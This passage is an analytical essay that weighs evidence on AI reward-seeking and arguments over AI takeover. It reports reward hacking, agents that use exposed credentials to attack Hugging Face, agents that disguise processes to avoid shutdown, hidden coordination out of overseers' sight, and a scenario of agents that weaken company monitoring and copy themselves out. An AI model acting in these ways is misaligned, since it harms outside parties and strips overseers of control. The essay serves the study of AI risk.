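Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 that research on AI scheming, the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating mistakes from the 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. Those researchers read human abilities into striking anecdotes and had no clear definition of what would count as language. Researchers are prone to the same error when they read a model's written reasoning, because it is fluent, often in the first person, and easy to quote.

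The warning applies to some of the most memorable evidence about reward-seeking. In one run, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they picked such transcripts by hand. The answer shows that a model can follow a grader's preference over a user's request, but not how often this happens or whether any stray instruction would have caused the same mistake. The Mythos model that spoiled its own solution is also a single case.

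The experiment with taught beliefs meets the objection much better. It reports rates over hundreds of runs, compares copies that differ only in their training documents, and includes conflicts between parties other than the grader. It could also have failed, as the attempt with Olmo 3 did. Vaid's planted cheats and the moved coin in CoinRun are similarly strong evidence, because in each case researchers changed one thing and counted what the agents did. The messages from the Hugging Face attack are revealing but weaker evidence, because nobody ran the same agents with a different belief about the scorer.

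Measurements inside a model can add to this evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal patterns for environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation helps cause the behaviour, and the evidence does not depend on trusting what the model writes.

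None of these experiments can distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both. The two kinds of model would behave differently if they believed that graders had lost all power over them. A model that valued approval for its own sake would still seek it, but one that had used it as a means would have no further reason to behave well.

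## Whether these failures point to loss of human control

OpenAI switched off the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. People would lose control only if nobody could switch AI systems off. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of this in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

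### From a cheated test to a takeover

We can write the route from today's failures to that outcome as six premises:

1. Some agents try to get a pass from their grader by means that people have forbidden.
2. More capable agents will have this goal, or another that people do not want, when they do important work.
3. Access, resources and freedom from interference would help them to achieve it.
4. They will seek these things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would take control away from people.
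5. They will be able to succeed, alone or in groups.
6. People will not notice and stop them in time.

The experiments with o3 and the Hugging Face attack support the first premise well. The other five premises are predictions, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gives each of the five an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a takeover by this route at $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Someone who gives each a 50% chance should put it at about 3%. Fairly small disagreements about each step can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion.

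The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a better-known version of the argument in 2021. It starts earlier, with the claims that developers will be able to build powerful agents, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find it much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Its later steps are that misaligned agents will seek power and that this will lead to the disempowerment of humanity.

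### What instrumental convergence has to show

Premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals favour gaining resources and avoiding interference. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. According to Bostrom, some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

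Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. An agent may not pursue something that would help it reach a goal, because it may also care about other things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for a takeover needs an even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That claim is roughly premise 4, and evidence for premise 3 does not establish it.

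A small model shows how much depends on those other concerns. Suppose that an agent with an amount $r$ of access passes its test with probability $1-e^{-r}$, and that it gives a weight $c$ to the harm each unit of access causes. It then chooses $r$ to maximise

$$1 - e^{-r} - cr$$

and stops at $r = \ln(1/c)$. With $c = 0.01$ it stops at about 4.6 units, and with $c$ ten times smaller at about 6.9. Only an agent that gives no weight at all to harm has a reason to go on without limit. This helps Thorstad's case, but the model does not say what 4.6 units would be in the real world. For the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the stopping point evidently lay somewhere beyond breaking into a company.

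The cases support premise 3. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted access to Hugging Face mainly to help them fool the scorer. The evidence on self-preservation is more mixed. Mythos 5 agents at Anthropic disguised their processes to keep them running, while volunteers on OpenAI's message board ended their own runs to help other agents. The volunteers' choice is consistent with self-preservation being an instrumental goal, because they mostly thought they could no longer pass and so had little use for staying in operation.

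### Counting possible goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. They defined an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to do well from there, over all the rewards it might turn out to have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can pick any of $k$ other states and stay there has power $k/(k+1)$, which is 2/3 for two states and 0.99 for 99.

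Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Moves that keep options open therefore tend to be best, and shutdown leaves only one option. With 99 alternatives, shutdown is the best choice in only one shuffle out of 100. They conjectured that agents that give weight to the distant future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

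Thorstad's neatest objection is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which an agent can move but which it can never leave. With 9,900 such states against the 99 alternatives, Dreamland is the best choice in 99% of shuffles. If the number of states were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make agents safe by adding enough harmless states. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the dream states are all much alike and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

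He also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would help an old woman across the street rather than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more likely to choose a crime. Power in Turner's sense is also not sinister by itself, because an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They also raise the question of which goals training produces, since Thorstad expects capable agents with reasonable training to learn roughly the right values. Training can still favor the wrong goals, even though it does not select them at random. In the run that OpenAI and Apollo Research studied, reward-seeking increased during training.

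Thorstad's evidence from language models is weaker, because it shows that a model can tell right from wrong, whereas premise 4 concerns what a model will do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. OpenAI's agents could also tell right from wrong in this sense. Many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but they attacked it anyway.

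Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given premise 4 the strong support that such a strong claim needs, though he does not claim to have shown that it is false. The 2026 incidents do not provide that support either.

### Why groups might become more ambitious

Anderson gives a different argument for premise 4. He argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because of how the groups form, how their goals drift, and which groups survive. He credits the core of this argument to a post by Hu and Mallen about the indirect risk of takeover from swarms of agents.

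The way a group forms can raise its share of agents with ambitious goals. An agent with such a goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it is more likely than other agents to get stuck and look for help. Suppose that 1% of agents have an ambitious goal and that 90% of these get stuck, compared with 5% of the rest. If only stuck agents join a group, about 15% of the group will have an ambitious goal.

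Whether these failures point to loss of human control depends on why agents get stuck. If 22% of the ordinary agents are stuck because their tasks are broken, the ambitious share of the group falls to about 4%. Most of the agents on OpenAI's board seem to have been stuck for that reason. Formation also cannot create ambition, so if no agent starts with an ambitious goal, one can arise only through drift.

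Anderson uses "drift" to mean that agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, and that more ambitious goals give an agent more reason to recruit others. He calls this step more speculative. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues give it little support, because concern for whales spread easily while several models rejected AI supremacy.

Selection is better supported by evidence. When developers or accidents wipe out some groups, the hidden and persistent ones remain. OpenAI erased its agents' first message board without realising what it was, and agents built another within days. OpenAI says the agents behind the second board came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed. Anderson thinks accounts of such incidents will also enter later models' training data and could strengthen the tendency, though he doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect.

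The argument that these failures point to loss of human control is weakest where it infers ambition from persistence. An agent can be extremely persistent in pursuing a narrow goal, such as answering one exam question. Anderson concedes that the group kept to "the unambitious goal of acquiring the answers to its cybersecurity evaluations". Between May and July, its methods grew from requesting a missing file to attacking the servers of another company, Hugging Face, but its purpose hardly changed.

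Groups may matter more for premise 5. Anthropic found that a coordinated group discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately with the same amount of computation. But Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where a group can do a lot before the defenders respond and can combine weaknesses that different agents found.

He also says a takeover attempt doesn't require agents with a lasting goal. Many agents at an AI company work on the same code, and something in that code could lead them all to misbehave at the same time, even though each had behaved well everywhere else. Evidence that today's models lack a consistent goal across settings would then be little reassurance.

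The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes a forecast of how such an episode might grow. In it, a hidden group of agents forms inside an AI company, recruits more capable models as they arrive, tries to align them with the group's interests, and weakens the company's security and monitoring. The first members would only need to stay hidden until better models joined them, and would not need to be able to take over anything themselves.

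### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's warning concerns this kind of future more than the failures of 2026. He told his audience in Toronto that the risk of a takeover within three years is high, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if AI development goes as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published a few days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers continue without precautions that slow them down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

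He also saw about a one in three chance that development at its present pace would produce superintelligence within a year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence developed at full speed well over 30% of the time. That fits his view that no current approach to alignment is more likely than not to work.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario in which a group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and finally overthrow the government.

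Christiano's case rests mostly on premises 5 and 6. He thinks AI companies are too poorly secured to stop others from stealing their models, so pausing would have serious drawbacks even after a clear warning. He also thinks their methods of assessing risk are too immature for them to notice trouble in time. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he disagrees with more optimistic people about whether such repairs will still work on systems far more capable than their makers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes his advice to the companies about their work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

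His percentages are an expert's judgement, and nobody can calculate them from the incidents. A reader could accept the earlier case studies and still reasonably give a much lower number, because none of those cases involved an agent that people could not stop.

### The case for an outlier

OpenAI interprets its own incident more narrowly, calling the attack an outlier in its technical report. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their work.

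The combination may be less rare than this suggests, because its three conditions are not independent. If each occurred independently in 10% of runs, all three would coincide in one run out of 1,000. But an impossible task keeps a persistent agent working longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to reach the message board the longer they worked. If the first condition usually leads to the other two, the combination could occur in almost one run out of ten.

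Some of the conduct also appeared without the full combination. On 13 May, an agent in an ordinary training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face using a login token that a user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. The attack is therefore harder to treat as an outlier, because agents in separate work had already used strangers' credentials on the same site.

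OpenAI's strongest evidence is that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software from its products instead of the light, generic instructions it gives research models. As a second safeguard, another model reviews risky commands before they run. In early trials, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript that OpenAI tested.

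These results count against the idea that the model would attack other systems wherever it had the chance. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports only how far the attack rate can fall, not how far it usually falls. If 5% of agents attack without the production set-up, even a hundredfold reduction leaves 50 attackers among 100,000 agents. OpenAI also notes that its research work often lacks the safeguards in its products, and the takeover that Christiano describes begins inside an AI company.

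More basically, the incident fell well short of a takeover because the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) makes this point, while noting that they did reach other companies' systems. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, but it could stop them once it understood.

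### Prompt loops and poor engineering

Some critics think it is a mistake to discuss what agents want. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as a simple program running in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. He argues that after thousands of unsupervised rounds, the program will almost certainly end up with a garbled version of its original aim, as in a game of telephone in which every message also triggers an action.

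Newport puts little trust in the agents' written reasoning. Studies have found that models sometimes give plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and models trained on science fiction can reproduce its plots when a prompt describes them as AI systems. He considers it close to research malpractice to present selected passages as evidence that a malicious mind is plotting.

He still thinks that OpenAI built an unreliable and dangerous system that committed a felony, that companies should stop running such experiments, and that regulators should hold them strictly liable for the damage. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also blames the company in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying it neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She thinks that talk of autonomous machines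 excuses OpenAI while making its products look powerful.

Newport is right that agents' written reasoning is weak evidence about motive. But a garbled aim should lead different agents in different directions, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked for days on the same problem of getting past a check they believed existed. The o3 experiment changed what the model believed about its grader, and the model's behavior changed to match, so this evidence doesn't depend on written reasoning. We would expect that change if the model was pursuing a goal, but not if its aim had been garbled as it passed between agents.

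Newport had also assumed that the swarm consisted of helpers that a few main programs had launched on purpose. After reading the investigators' account, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops. He said the most unexpected part of the incident was that the loops left messages for one another.

His argument puts him closer to people who are alarmed than its tone suggests. Premises 5 and 6 don't depend on whether an agent has a mind, and a loop that nobody can stop would be just as hard to live with if it had none. He disagrees with Christiano because he thinks companies can decline to build these systems and still have powerful AI for particular jobs.

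### The rules between agents

Another view is that the risk comes as much from the rules under which agents interact as from any agent's goals. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on research into how human communities manage shared resources and produce reliable knowledge. The same people can behave very differently under different rules about who may take part, who has authority and what earns a reward, and he expects the same of agents. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that agents can do harm together even when each follows a perfect specification.

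Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions of AI agents. Agents should contribute to the shared resources they use. Those in authority should be accountable and open to challenge, and separate bodies should handle jobs that need different standards. Judgements should come from independent sources, because copies of one model tend to share its errors. Criticism should lead to corrections, people should set the purposes, and the rules should change when they work badly.

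Several of the earlier results fit this view. The agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested shared a deadline far better when they knew the release manager's priorities. In Vaid's experiments, a label on a teammate's code strongly affected whether agents copied a cheat. OpenAI's comparison of set-ups also fits, since the company changed only the instructions and software around a model.

However, rules can serve a bad purpose as efficiently as a good one. The agents on OpenAI's board had project owners, vetoes and a division of labour, which helped them attack Hugging Face. They also broke rules that OpenAI had given them. Törnberg acknowledges that informal practices can undermine formal rules, and that openness can help agents coordinate without permission as well as help people watch them. He accepts that principles from human institutions may not work on agents that developers can copy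 or replace at will.

He therefore wants experiments in which matched populations of agents do the same work under different rules. His example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal he designed and runs for AI research agents. So far it illustrates the method but provides no evidence that the principles work.

An extended version of Törnberg's experiment could test his position. Researchers would give two models, one known to seek reward and one not, the same impossible tasks under two sets of rules. Under the first set, agents could talk freely. Under the second, people would read the messages, and agents could report a broken task without penalty. If the second set nearly eliminated attacks by both models, that would be evidence against the view that the danger lies mainly in the agents' goals. If the reward-seeking model attacked about as often under both sets, that would be evidence against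 Törnberg's position.

### What should change people's minds

Hardly anyone in this dispute needs to reject premise 1 or premise 3, though Newport would describe them without mentioning goals. Alarmed and more sceptical people disagree about the other four premises, and either side could observe something relevant to each.

| Premise | What should worry a sceptic | What should reassure the alarmed |
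|---|---|---|
| 2. Unwanted goals persist in important work | Agents attack outsiders despite solvable tasks and production safeguards | More capable models leave outsiders alone even with impossible tasks, plenty of time and peers urging them on |
| 4. Agents seek enough power to take control | A group keeps gathering access after its members know they have passed | Groups disband once they have a reliable way to pass |
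| 5. Agents can succeed | Agents copy their own weights to computers outside their developer's control | Capable models fail to do so in repeated, realistic trials |
| 6. People will not stop them in time | Developers keep discovering hidden groups weeks after they form | Staff who have had no warning catch planted groups within hours |

The July attack cannot settle premise 4, because the agents expected the scorer to reject their flag and so always had a reason to seek more access. Researchers could put a similar group in a closed environment, give it a method that its members know to be reliable, and watch what they do next. If they submitted their answers and stopped, that would be good evidence that they had no goal beyond the test.

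Premise 6 is the hardest to test, because a takeover would prove it too late for anyone to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes watching for earlier signs, using warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of control are fundamentally compromised). In April and June 2025, the institute ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at an AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. OpenAI did not do much better the following year. Its agents left their first notes for one another on 12 May 2026. OpenAI erased their messages once without understanding what they were, and took its first steps to contain the incident only on 20 July, 69 days after the first notes.
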